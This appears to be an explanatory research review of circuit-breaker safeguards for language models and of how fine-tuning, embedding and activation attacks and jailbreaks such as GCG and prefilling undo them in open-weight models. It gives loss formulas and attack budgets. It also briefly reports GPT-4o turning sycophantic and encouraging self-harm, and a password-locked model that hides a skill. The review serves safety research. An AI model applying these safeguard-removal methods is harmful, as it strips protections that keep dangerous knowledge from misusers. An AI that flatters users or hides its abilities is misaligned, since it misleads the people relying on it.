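# Circuit breakers under adversarial fine-tuning: tests of tamper resistance in open-weight models

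## How circuit breakers work, and why open weights are a harder test

Circuit breakers, named after the electrical switch that cuts off a dangerous current, are a safeguard for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Zou, Phan and colleagues proposed them in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) as an alternative to training a model to refuse. When a model starts to produce harmful content, the method disrupts its internal activity so that the answer turns into nonsense.

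Circuit breakers resisted most hostile prompts in the original tests. Open-weight models are a harder test because anyone can download the trained parameters and train the model further. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is among the studies that have since found that such training undoes circuit breaking. Tampering means directly changing a model's weights or internal activations, rather than only choosing its prompts. Tamper resistance is how much tampering a safeguard withstands before the suppressed behaviour or knowledge returns.

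### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta that appears in most circuit-breaker experiments, has about eight billion of them. The weights stay the same from one prompt to the next.

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers for the next layer. These intermediate numbers are called activations, and, as Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* explains, they take different values for different inputs. At any one layer, the activations for a word or word fragment form a long list of numbers, or vector, which has a length and a direction.

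Fine-tuning is further training on additional data after the main training run. At each step a program runs a small batch of texts through the model, computes a penalty called the loss, and shifts the weights slightly so as to lower it. Doing this for every weight of a large model is expensive. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheap substitute that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. If W is an original weight matrix and x the input to it, the output becomes

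y = Wx + BAx

where A and B are the added matrices, together called an adapter. They are long and thin, which is where the saving comes from. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a pair of LoRA matrices of rank 16 for the same layer holds 131,072. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, *LoRA* (2021) reported a reduction in trainable parameters of up to 10,000 times. The matrix B usually starts at zero, according to *BaLoRA* (2026), so a new adapter has no effect until training changes it. Afterwards the developer can add BA to W and is left with one ordinary set of weights.

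### Release without monitoring or recall

A closed model runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor for misuse, filter inputs and outputs, and replace the model when something goes wrong. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) uses two OpenAI models to show how open-weight models differ. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It can't do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month, because the existing copies are on other people's machines.

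Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this is a significant barrier for many casual misusers, though a motivated person can still find a copy that someone else saved or rehosted. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, calls open releases "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The company also cannot see what people do with the weights, and anyone who removes the safeguards can share the altered model with any number of others.

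Filters outside the model offer little help, since users who run the model on their own hardware can leave them out. Lasting protection has to be built into the weights, as circuit breaking is, but users can change the weights too. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make undoing it onerous. On that view, researchers can measure tamper resistance by how many training steps, tokens or examples it takes to undo the safeguard.

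Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. Size offers little protection for models of seven or eight billion parameters, like those in the main circuit-breaker experiments. Zou and colleagues trained their safeguard into each of these models in 20 minutes on one GPU.

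### Attacks on prompts, on activations and on weights

A prompt attack changes only the text that the model reads. Jailbreaks are prompt attacks written to get past a safeguard. Some are hand-written stories or role-plays, and others are found by automated search. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite a request until it works. GCG uses the target model's gradients (the same signals that guide training) to find a string of characters that makes a compliant answer more likely. In a prefilling attack, the attacker also writes the first words of the model's answer, and the model continues from there.

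Attacks on activations change the numbers passing through the model while it runs, without changing its weights. A model first converts each word fragment into a vector called an input embedding. An attacker who runs the model can optimise these vectors directly, even to values that match no word fragment. Another version adds a fixed vector to the activations in the middle layers to make refusal less likely. Che and colleagues count both as tampering.

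An attack on the weights makes a lasting change, after which the model answers requests without needing a trick in the prompt. The most studied attack of this kind is adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training meant to restore what a safeguard suppresses. Benign fine-tuning, which uses ordinary text and is not meant to remove anything, can also weaken safeguards. In experiments by Che and colleagues, tampering attacks took less computation than the best prompt attacks.

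### Representation rerouting step by step

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves it able to answer them, so any prompt that gets past the refusal gets the answer. Zou and colleagues reasoned that a model has to pass through certain internal states to write a harmful answer, whatever the prompt, and that a safeguard could target those states without anyone having to foresee the prompts. They call activations "representations", and the main form of their method is representation rerouting (RR). Below, "circuit breaking" always means RR.

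The procedure needs two sets of texts. For the harmful set, Zou and colleagues had an uncensored model write requests and answers, then removed any that closely resembled the test questions. Llama-3 already refused many such requests, and a model that is refusing does not produce the activations the method targets, so they added examples containing only the harmful answer. The retain set holds texts on which the model should not change: ordinary conversations, harmless questions that sound dangerous and, for Llama-3, examples of proper refusals.

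Circuit breaker training also needs two copies of the model, a frozen reference and one with LoRA adapters in every linear layer from layer 0 to layer 20. Training changes only these adapters.

At each step the program draws a batch from both sets. It runs the harmful texts through both copies and compares their activations at layers 10 and 20. With a for the frozen copy's activation vector and b for the adapted copy's, the rerouting loss is

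L_s = ReLU(cos(a, b)), where cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. ReLU turns negative values into 0. Suppose the frozen copy gives (1, 0). If the adapted copy gives (0.6, 0.8), both vectors have length 1 and the loss is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, so training keeps pushing them apart. If the adapted copy gives (0, 1), the loss is 0 and training stops pushing them apart. If it gives (−0.6, 0.8), the cosine similarity is −0.6, which ReLU turns into 0, so moving past a right angle doesn't lower the loss further.

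On the retain texts the aim is the reverse. The retain loss is the straight-line distance between the two copies' activations:

L_r = ‖a − b‖₂

Here the pair (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) would cost about 0.89, and only identical vectors cost nothing. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses, and the weighting shifts as it goes on:

L = c_s L_s + c_r L_r, with c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = αt/2T

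In these formulas, t is the current step, T is the total number of steps and α is a constant. For Llama-3, Zou and colleagues set α to 10 and T to 150. The rerouting loss starts with a weight of almost 10 and the retain loss with a weight of almost 0. At step 75 the weights are 7.5 and 2.5, and at step 150 both are 5. This order makes sense because the LoRA adapter has no effect at first, so the two copies are identical, the cosine is 1 and there is no damage to ordinary text to repair.

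Zou and colleagues then checked whether the activations behaved as intended. When they prefilled the opening of a harmful answer, the two copies' activations were similar at layer 5 but diverged sharply from layer 10 on, before the model had generated any text of its own. In another case, the activations diverged later, and the model began a harmful answer before drifting into meaningless text.

A closely related method, RMU, appears in many of the same tests. RMU is an unlearning method, which trains a finished model to suppress chosen knowledge. It does this by pushing the model's activations on chosen texts towards a random direction. When Zou and colleagues used RMU's loss in their own procedure, training failed to converge on Llama-3. On Mistral-7B, RMU's loss blocked more attacks than RR but reduced general ability more.

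### The results of 2024

Zou and colleagues tested both models on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks, and used a classifier to judge whether the model had complied. The table shows some of their results as the percentage of requests on which the attack succeeded.

| Condition | Llama-3-8B, original | Llama-3-8B with RR | Mistral-7B, original | Mistral-7B with RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
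| No attack | 12.4 | 1.2 | 57.8 | 4.9 |
| PAIR | 18.7 | 7.5 | 69.5 | 23.3 |
| GCG | 44.5 | 2.5 | 88.7 | 11.2 |
| Prefilling | 84.9 | 3.3 | 95.0 | 4.9 |
| Input embeddings | 80.4 | 9.6 | 92.1 | 15.7 |
| Direction added to activations | 91.2 | 8.7 | 73.7 | 6.2 |
| Average of all ten conditions | 38.1 | 3.8 | 76.7 | 9.8 |

The improvement was broad as well as large. The paper compared circuit breaking with a version of Mistral-7B that other researchers had trained specifically to resist GCG. That model did slightly better against GCG, with an attack success rate of 7.8%, but its average across attacks was 31.7% because the training carried over poorly to other attacks. Circuit breaking involved no training against specific attacks. However, its protection depended on the harmful texts used in training. Models trained on a single category of harm were best protected in that category, and training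 on a narrow category such as cybercrime carried over less well to others than training on a broad one.

Circuit breakers hardly changed the models' general ability. On MT-Bench, which grades written answers out of 10, Llama-3-8B went from 8.05 to 8.00 and Mistral-7B from 7.60 to 7.53. The average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by half a point for Llama-3-8B and did not fall for Mistral-7B. Llama-3-8B did refuse more harmless requests, turning down 6.2% of a real-world sample, up from 2.2%.

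A later attempt to reproduce the method suggests a slightly larger, though still small, loss of capability. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B lost 0.18 points on MT-Bench after retraining with the official recipe. In the same comparison, the circuit-broken model released by Zou and colleagues scored 0.76 points above the original model, which *AnchorRep* does not explain.

The reported resistance to attack held up less well. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, soon reached 100% success with stronger attacks on input embeddings. Zou and colleagues had called such attacks an "unrealistically strong threat model". That is fair for a hosted chatbot, where users can send only text, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can feed it any embeddings they choose.

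### What the loss leaves out

Both parts of the loss compare the two copies of the model at the current training step, and neither accounts for later changes to the weights. Even if training brings the rerouting loss to zero and the retain loss close to zero, a short run of further training may still undo the rerouting.

There was reason to suspect that a little fine-tuning could undo circuit breaking, which is itself a small change to the weights, made by 150 steps of LoRA training on a model that already has the harmful knowledge. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) offers some evidence that circuit breaking blocks access to a skill without erasing it. The experiment used a model that shows a certain skill only when the prompt contains a password, and added circuit breaking to guard the state without the password. When the password was given,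 the model's accuracy stayed within 0.04 of its level without circuit breaking. Removing the circuit-breaking adapter restored the model's earlier behaviour.

The 2024 evaluation could not have detected this, because none of the ten conditions behind its averages changes the model's weights. One involves no attack, seven work through text, and two work on embeddings or activations. The appendices to Zou and colleagues' paper add tests on images and software agents, but no fine-tuning attack. This omission was ordinary at the time. Che and colleagues note that the safety testing Meta reported doing before it released Llama 2 and Llama 3 included no tampering attacks. As late as 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before releasing it.

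## How fine-tuning restores what circuit breakers suppress

In 2025, Che and colleagues ran the kind of test that the original evaluation had left out. They used eight unlearning methods, including circuit breaking, to suppress biology knowledge in Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then attacked the resulting models in eleven ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt. The other six were tampering attacks: three kinds of fine-tuning, one attack on the input embeddings, one on the activations of an inner layer, and one that deleted the 15% of weights that seemed to matter least.

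### The unlearning score

Using circuit breaking for unlearning only requires different training texts. Che and colleagues replaced the harmful conversations with 1,600 excerpts from biology papers, each at most 512 tokens (word fragments) long, and took the retain texts from Wikipedia. They measured unlearning with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. The questions test harmless expert knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, so a high score does not mean a model could help someone cause harm.

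An unlearning method can bring the WMDP-Bio score down simply by making the model worse at everything. The unlearning score corrects for this by subtracting the loss of general ability:

U = [(W − W′) − (G − G′)] / (W − 0.25)

Here W and W′ are the WMDP-Bio accuracies before and after unlearning, and G and G′ are the model's general ability before and after. General ability is a weighted average of scores on three tests. The multiple-choice tests MMLU and AGIEval count for a quarter each. MT-Bench, rescaled to 0–1, counts for half because it detects a loss of fluency. The original model scores 0 by definition. A score of 1 means that WMDP-Bio accuracy has fallen to the level of guessing and general ability has not changed.

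Circuit breaking lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26. General ability was

G = 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.25 × 0.41 + 0.5 × 0.78 = 0.6525

before unlearning and

G′ = 0.25 × 0.61 + 0.25 × 0.44 + 0.5 × 0.76 = 0.6425

afterwards, a loss of 0.01. The unlearning score is therefore

U = (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45 ≈ 0.96

which was the highest of the eight.

### What the attacks recovered

Of the other methods, gradient difference trains the model to predict biology texts badly and other texts well. RepNoise pushes activations on the biology texts towards random noise, and ELM trains the model to write as if it did not know the subject. PB&J alters the activations to harm biology answers as much as possible and other answers as little as possible. One variant of RMU adds latent adversarial training (LAT), in which the model learns to behave safely while the trainer disturbs its activations. TAR, from *Tamper-Resistant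 Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks.

The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy before and after the most effective attack of each type. The share recovered is the fraction of the suppressed accuracy that the best tampering attack restored. For circuit breaking it is (0.66 − 0.26) / (0.70 − 0.26), or about 91%.

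| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Share recovered | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaking (RR) | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 91% | 0.96 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 102% | 0.95 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 85% | 0.85 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 70% | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 88% | 0.78 |
| RMU with LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 84% | 0.73 |
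| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 93% | 0.17 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 19% | 0.09 |

Circuit breaking withstood prompt attacks almost perfectly, with the best of five recovering only two points of accuracy, but tampering recovered forty. The study covered 65 models, including eight saved stages of training for each method. On 64 of them, the better of two adversarial fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack.

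These attacks were small. Che and colleagues give the limit for fine-tuning as 16 steps and 128 examples, although their list of settings includes four runs with 400 examples and 25 to 50 steps. Even 50 steps is a third of the 150 that Zou and colleagues used to install circuit breaking in Llama-3. The shortest attack, a single step on 64 examples, raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

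All the models in the experiment descend from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and other models may behave differently. Recovering multiple-choice accuracy is also not the same as recovering a broader ability. The UK AI Security Institute ran a separate biology evaluation on the same models, and the gain an attack produced on WMDP-Bio did not strongly predict the result of that evaluation.

### The wrapper explanation

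A common explanation for such quick recovery is that training a finished model adds a thin "wrapper" over knowledge that stays in the weights. The idea goes back to work by Jain and colleagues in 2023, one of many studies in which brief fine-tuning restored capabilities that earlier training had suppressed.

Fine-tuning a circuit-broken model may undo the rerouting of its activations first. On a biology text, the model predicts the next token badly because its activations no longer point in directions that the later layers can use. Each step of fine-tuning changes the weights in the direction that reduces this error fastest. If the weights still hold the knowledge, turning the activations back reduces the error much faster than learning the biology from scratch.

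Che and colleagues measured test scores, so the claim that the knowledge survived in the weights is an inference from how little training it took to restore those scores. The one-step attack used at most 32,768 tokens from biology papers classed as non-hazardous, which could hardly have taught a model the answers. Some of the other attacks are weaker evidence because they trained on papers from the collection that the unlearning had targeted, so part of the gain could be new learning. A more direct check is to fine-tune a model that never learned the subject. The Deep Ignorance study did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models, after removing the relevant texts from their training data.

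Circuit breaking can be pictured as a wrapper around the original model, because the whole safeguard fits into a LoRA adapter. All three methods that Che and colleagues trained with LoRA (circuit breaking, ELM and gradient difference) lost more than 90% of their suppression. But four of the five methods that changed the model's own weights still lost between 70% and 88%, so LoRA cannot be the main cause of the loss.

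Adversarial fine-tuning also seems to exploit a weakness that prompts do not. When Che and colleagues analysed which attacks worked on which models, three factors accounted for 89% of the variation. The largest separated adversarial fine-tuning from all other attacks, while benign fine-tuning behaved much like the simpler prompt attacks. This fits the idea that adversarial fine-tuning removes the wrapper while prompts bypass it, though a statistical grouping cannot establish the mechanism.

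### Refusal of harmful requests

Zou and colleagues designed circuit breaking to stop harmful answers, and such a safeguard might survive fine-tuning better than one meant to hide a whole subject. Che and colleagues tested this on nine existing versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including the circuit-broken model released by Zou and colleagues. Their fine-tuning attacks used 16 to 64 examples and 2 to 16 steps. Every version trained to refuse was vulnerable, and on each, the best fine-tuning attack did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. But fine-tuning did not generally beat Cascade, Haize Labs' proprietary multi-turn attack.

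In a larger test, *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion parameters. Eight of the attacks fine-tuned the models on 1,350 examples. Two used ordinary books, to imitate a developer who weakens a safeguard by accident. The other six used harmful requests with answers, sometimes translated into French or combined with jailbreak prompts. The ninth attack optimised input embeddings.

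Poorly chosen training settings, such as the learning rate and number of steps, can make a weak safeguard look strong. Hossain and colleagues therefore tried 40 combinations of settings for each model and fine-tuning attack, with runs of 16 to 1,024 steps. They kept the trial with the highest StrongREJECT score, which rates from 0 to 1 how fully and usefully a model answers harmful requests. They did not run this search for the embedding attack, which took seven to eight times as much compute per run.

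They also excluded any trial in which the model lost more than 10% of its pre-attack general ability. For example, a model that started at 44% on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, could fall no lower than 39.6%. Without this limit, the search can favour models that agree to everything but can no longer help. In one case, full fine-tuning cut a defended Llama-3-8B's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 40% to almost nothing.

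Within that limit, every model, including the circuit-broken Llama-3-8B, had a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 after at least one attack. After the malicious attacks, the circuit-broken model and three other defended models refused roughly 9% to 13% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model. The refusal rate alone would be a poor test of circuit breaking, which is meant to produce nonsense rather than a refusal. The StrongREJECT score is a better test because it also reflects how specific and convincing the answers are, so nonsense would score badly.

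Contrastive representation learning (CRL), an extension of circuit breaking, did not help either. It trains the model to cluster its activations for harmful prompts, which makes detailed answers to them harder to produce. Its developers intended it to resist attacks on prompts and embeddings. Across the malicious attacks in TamperBench, the CRL model averaged 0.85, the same as the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

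### TAR and the price of resistance

TAR was the one method in Che and colleagues' comparison that largely withstood fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues start from a model that already has a safeguard, for which they suggest circuit breaking as one option, and then train it to keep that safeguard under attack. At each step, the program fine-tunes the current model in a simulated attack, measures how much of the safeguard remains, and adjusts the weights from before the attack so that more of it would survive. In simplified notation, training minimises

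L = λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. E is the average over the attacks used in training, and the constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between resistance and general ability. Unlike the losses in circuit breaking, L_TR depends on what the weights would become after an attack.

How well the safeguard resists an attack depends heavily on the choice of L_TR. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to make the attacker's prediction errors as large as possible. The errors rose sharply for the first few steps of an attack and then fell again, so an attacker who kept training would still have succeeded. For suppressing knowledge, they got better results by making the attacked model as uncertain as possible about the next token, which held back the attacker throughout the simulated run. They report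 that the finished safeguard resisted hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, in tests with up to 26 different attacks.

Che and colleagues' results partly support this. The best tampering attack raised TAR's WMDP-Bio accuracy only from 0.28 to 0.36. (Their text mentions a fine-tuning attack that gained more than 10 points, which does not match the eight-point gain in their table.) But the TAR model scored 0.12 on MT-Bench, on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.78 for the original model, and it often struggled to write fluent text. This is why its unlearning score was only 0.09.

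Hossain and colleagues also found damage in weights released by TAR's developers, so the way Che and colleagues trained their versions does not fully explain it. Before any attack, the released model scored 16% on MMLU-Pro, against 44% for the undefended model. It failed to choose an answer letter in 22% of its responses, but accuracy rose only to 24% when another language model graded the answers by their content, so most of the drop was a real loss of ability. After malicious fine-tuning, the TAR model refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model, but its worst-case StrongREJECT score was still above 0.74, like those of all the other models tested.

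Tamirisa and colleagues themselves point out that a developer could get strong tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with noise, at the cost of a useless model. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, built this trade-off into a single measure. They fine-tuned eleven models for 500 steps and tested each one every 100 steps. Each time, they multiplied a safety score by a capability score:

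TRS(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)

Safety is the error rate on WMDP-Bio, so it again covers only harmless proxy knowledge. Capability is the average accuracy on three general tests. The final result is the area under the TRS curve over the whole run, which on the reported scale is effectively the average TRS.

TAR came last with 0.145. Its safety score averaged 0.917 and its capability score 0.144. A model that guessed every answer would have a safety score of 0.75, so TAR did worse than guessing on the biology questions, most likely because it often gave no valid answer. The circuit-broken model scored 0.297, slightly below the 0.316 of an undefended Llama 3.1 8B, and a model with LAT scored 0.321. These three can't be ranked, because the differences are small, each test had only 100 questions, and the circuit-broken model was built on Llama 3, not Llama 3.1. Still, circuit breaking showed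 no advantage over the undefended model.

### How changes to an attack overturn claims of durability

TAR's developers tried to anticipate a wide range of attackers by varying the learning rate, optimiser and batch size, and by adding any new attack they found that broke an intermediate version. But an attacker can try something the developers didn't think of. Qi and colleagues showed in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) that small changes to an attack can overturn a claim that a safeguard is durable. Che and colleagues cite that work alongside their own as evidence that attackers can easily undo even defences built to resist tampering.

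According to a review by Casper and colleagues, developers of tamper defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but in other researchers' tests, the best defences resisted only several hundred.

In an earlier version of TamperBench, CRL looked like an improvement, averaging about 0.52 under malicious attacks compared with 0.77 for the undefended model. However, its worst-case score was within 0.01 of the undefended model's. The attacks in that version were also weaker. Direct fine-tuning used 64 harmful examples, and attacks combining fine-tuning with jailbreak prompts used 5,000 examples, of which only 2% were harmful. In the current version, the malicious fine-tuning attacks use 1,350 examples, all harmful, and CRL's advantage has disappeared.

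More data does not always make such a large difference. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best StrongREJECT scores from about 0.63 to about 0.7. Hossain and colleagues also varied the format of the training conversations, because earlier work had found that it can affect how well an attack works. Some safeguards fail without any fine-tuning, for example when a user compresses the model by storing its weights at lower precision.

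## The Deep Ignorance experiment: circuit breakers against filtered training data

Circuit breaking is meant to suppress knowledge that a model has already learned. Data filtering removes texts on a chosen subject from the data before training, so the model has little chance to learn about it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained language models from scratch with and without texts on certain areas of biology, added circuit breaking to some, and attacked all the models with far more fine-tuning than Che and colleagues had used. The team came from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

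### Training with and without the biology texts

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens in two stages. The first 500 billion tokens came from about 410 million English web documents. The last 50 billion, used in a stage called annealing, were split evenly between web pages and more specialised material, such as scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and instructions with answers. The filtered models trained on a little of their remaining data more than once to reach the same total. All other settings were the same, so differences between the models should come from the filtering.

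The first filter is a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which flags any document containing at least two of them. To build it, the team had a language model extract terms from 15,231 papers in the collection that accompanies WMDP-Bio, then check each term for relevance. They kept terms that were distinctive of those papers compared with general biology. In a test on labelled documents, the blocklist caught 98% of those on the target subjects, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were on those subjects.

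The second filter is a classifier, a small language model that the team trained on 198,184 labelled documents. It is applied only to documents flagged by the blocklist, and it estimates the probability that each passage contains the unwanted knowledge. If the estimate for any passage is above 1.05%, the whole document is removed.

O'Brien and colleagues concentrated on two versions:

- The strong filter uses the blocklist alone throughout. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the first stage and 9.36% in annealing.
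- The weak filter treats the first stage identically but adds the classifier in annealing, where it removed 4.96% of the documents. Documents that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had cleared took their place.

Both versions of the filter deliberately remove too much. The weak filter discarded, for example, a news story about oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic and a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short. Building and applying the filters took only 0.83% as much computation as training the model, even with the classifier running in both stages. The larger practical drawback is that a developer has to filter before training, which took about five days on 128 GPUs per model, whereas circuit breaking can be added to a finished model in minutes.

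### The circuit-breaking models

For comparison, the team applied circuit breaking to the model already trained on unfiltered data, using LoRA adapters at six layers between layers 5 and 30. They also trained a version that combined circuit breaking with latent adversarial training (LAT), using four optimisation steps to find each adversarial perturbation of the activations.

O'Brien and colleagues chose circuit breaking because they read Che and colleagues as having found it the state of the art in tamper resistance. That reading is generous, because circuit breaking had the highest unlearning score in that comparison but five of the other seven methods lost less of their suppression to tampering. O'Brien's team left out TAR because it takes a lot of compute and is delicate to train, and because earlier tests had found that it damaged fluency and still resisted fine-tuning poorly. They also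 argue that circuit breaking with LAT is a similar algorithm, the main difference being that LAT's simulated attacker changes activations and TAR's changes weights. That difference matters because the study's main attack also changes weights. The experiment therefore compares filtering with a widely used safeguard that earlier tests had already shown to be weak against fine-tuning.

### Two cleaned-up versions of WMDP-Bio

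WMDP-Bio measures only harmless proxy knowledge, and a model can score well above chance on it without reading the questions. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. When O'Brien and colleagues showed three larger language models only the answer options, the models scored between 50% and 55%.

The team therefore made two stricter versions. For the robust multiple-choice set, they dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly without seeing the question, which left 868. The other version, the cloze set, never shows the options together. The program gives the model the question, measures how probable the model finds each of the four answers, and counts the most probable as its choice:

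score(answer) = log P(answer | question) / length of answer

Dividing by length stops the test from favouring short answers. The team excluded questions that make no sense without a list of options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer, which left 1,076 questions in this set.

### Scores before any attack

On the robust multiple-choice set, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the strongly filtered one 34.7%. The share of above-chance accuracy that filtering removed is

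(43.2 − 34.7) / (43.2 − 25) = 8.5 / 18.2 ≈ 47%

About half of the measurable knowledge seems to remain. On the cloze set, however, the strongly filtered model scored 24.4%, no better than guessing, compared with 36.3% for the unfiltered model.

The table shows these and other results from *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, EleutherAI's public download page for the model. The multiple-choice scores on that page differ slightly from those above, and by them the share that the strong filter removed would be 42%. General ability is the average of four tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading.

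| Model | Robust multiple choice | Cloze | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Unfiltered, circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | 54.1% |
| Unfiltered, circuit breaking with LAT | 27.4% | 24.4% | 56.4% |
| Strong filter, circuit breaking | 25.0% | 26.1% | 52.6% |
| Strong filter, circuit breaking with LAT | 27.8% | 24.0% | 56.6% |

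Before any attack, circuit breaking looks better than filtering on multiple choice, and with LAT it matches the strong filter on the cloze set. Differences of a point or two in general ability mean little. Nearly all of the weak filter's apparent gain in general ability comes from LAMBADA, a reading test on which the unfiltered model's score had dropped from 63% to 47% during annealing.

The filtered models may do so much better when they can see the answer options partly because the robust set still contains clues. The published figures imply that the best of the three larger models would score about 34% on it without seeing any questions, which is close to the filtered models' scores. A failed side experiment also suggests that clues matter. The team had a language model rewrite the WMDP papers with false biology and added the results to the training data, expecting this to lower the scores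 further, but it often raised them. False statements shouldn't teach correct answers, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the biological vocabulary helped the models exploit patterns in the options.

Deep Ignorance also tested whether the filtered models scored badly only because they had seen too few multiple-choice questions. Further training on 98,764 multiple-choice documents raised the scores of the unfiltered and weakly filtered models by about two points each, so the gap between them barely changed.

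### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

In the main attack, the team fine-tuned each model on two passes through the 24,453 WMDP papers, which came to 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps. They ran the attack four times per model, twice changing all the weights and twice using LoRA, and it took about 17 hours on two GPUs. The papers include those from which experts wrote the test questions, so the attack targeted the knowledge being tested. The longest earlier attack of this kind that O'Brien and colleagues list ran for 3,000 steps with one example per step.

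Circuit breaking failed early, with accuracy returning to baseline levels "after only a minor amount of tampering", according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a plain-language summary of the study. The paper plots accuracy as curves without listing the values, so it gives no exact number of steps for this failure. Che and colleagues found that 16 to 50 steps were enough on a different model, which gives a rough idea of the scale.

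The filtered models also improved, but much less. After the full 305 million tokens, they were still "well below the no-filtering baseline", as O'Brien wrote in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*. The study describes this as more than ten times the tamper resistance of safeguards that developers add after training. That claim depends on EleutherAI's definition, which counts filtering as tamper-resistant if the score after the attack stays below the baseline. A filtered model can therefore regain some of its lost accuracy and still pass. The group expects that a filtered model would eventually learn the subject from enough good data, and hopes that this kind of resistance is sufficient against attackers who lack such data.

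To test benign fine-tuning, the team trained the models in the same way on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working too, with or without LAT. The filtered models' WMDP-Bio scores did not change.

These two results are the best evidence for the wrapper explanation, which holds that circuit breaking leaves the knowledge in the weights. If the circuit-broken model had regained its accuracy by learning from the attack papers, the filtered models should have improved about as quickly when trained on the same papers. The filters also removed a lot of neighbouring biology, which might make the filtered models slower learners, but the Wikipedia test largely answers this objection. Training on the articles did not raise the filtered models' WMDP-Bio scores, so the circuit-broken model probably already knew the answers rather than learning them from the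 articles.

O'Brien and colleagues also attacked the models' activations, optimising perturbations at five layers so that the model would answer 32 practice questions correctly. On multiple-choice questions, this worked surprisingly well against the filtered models, and circuit breaking with LAT held up better. On the cloze set, the same attack failed against the filtered models. The team suggests that the perturbations gave these models a general trick for choosing between options, since they could hardly have supplied biology that the models had never learned.

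### Facts supplied in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data can still get the missing knowledge from its prompt, for example when a search tool fetches a document. Circuit breaking can partly prevent this. To test this, the team had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 WMDP papers. These questions also cover proxy knowledge. The team tested each model twice, once with only the questions ("closed-book") and once with the relevant abstract in the prompt ("open-book").

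The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts and near the unfiltered model with them. Filtered models with circuit breaking mostly failed to answer even when the prompt contained the answer, because circuit breaking acts whenever the subject comes up, wherever the information comes from.

For an open-weight model, however, that protection lasts only as long as the circuit breaking does. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models first and then supplied the abstracts, no combination of defences held. They point out that this attack may gain little, because a person who can find the right document can also read it without the model. That argument is reasonable for single facts in an abstract, but weaker where the difficulty lies in understanding or combining documents, which the test did not measure.

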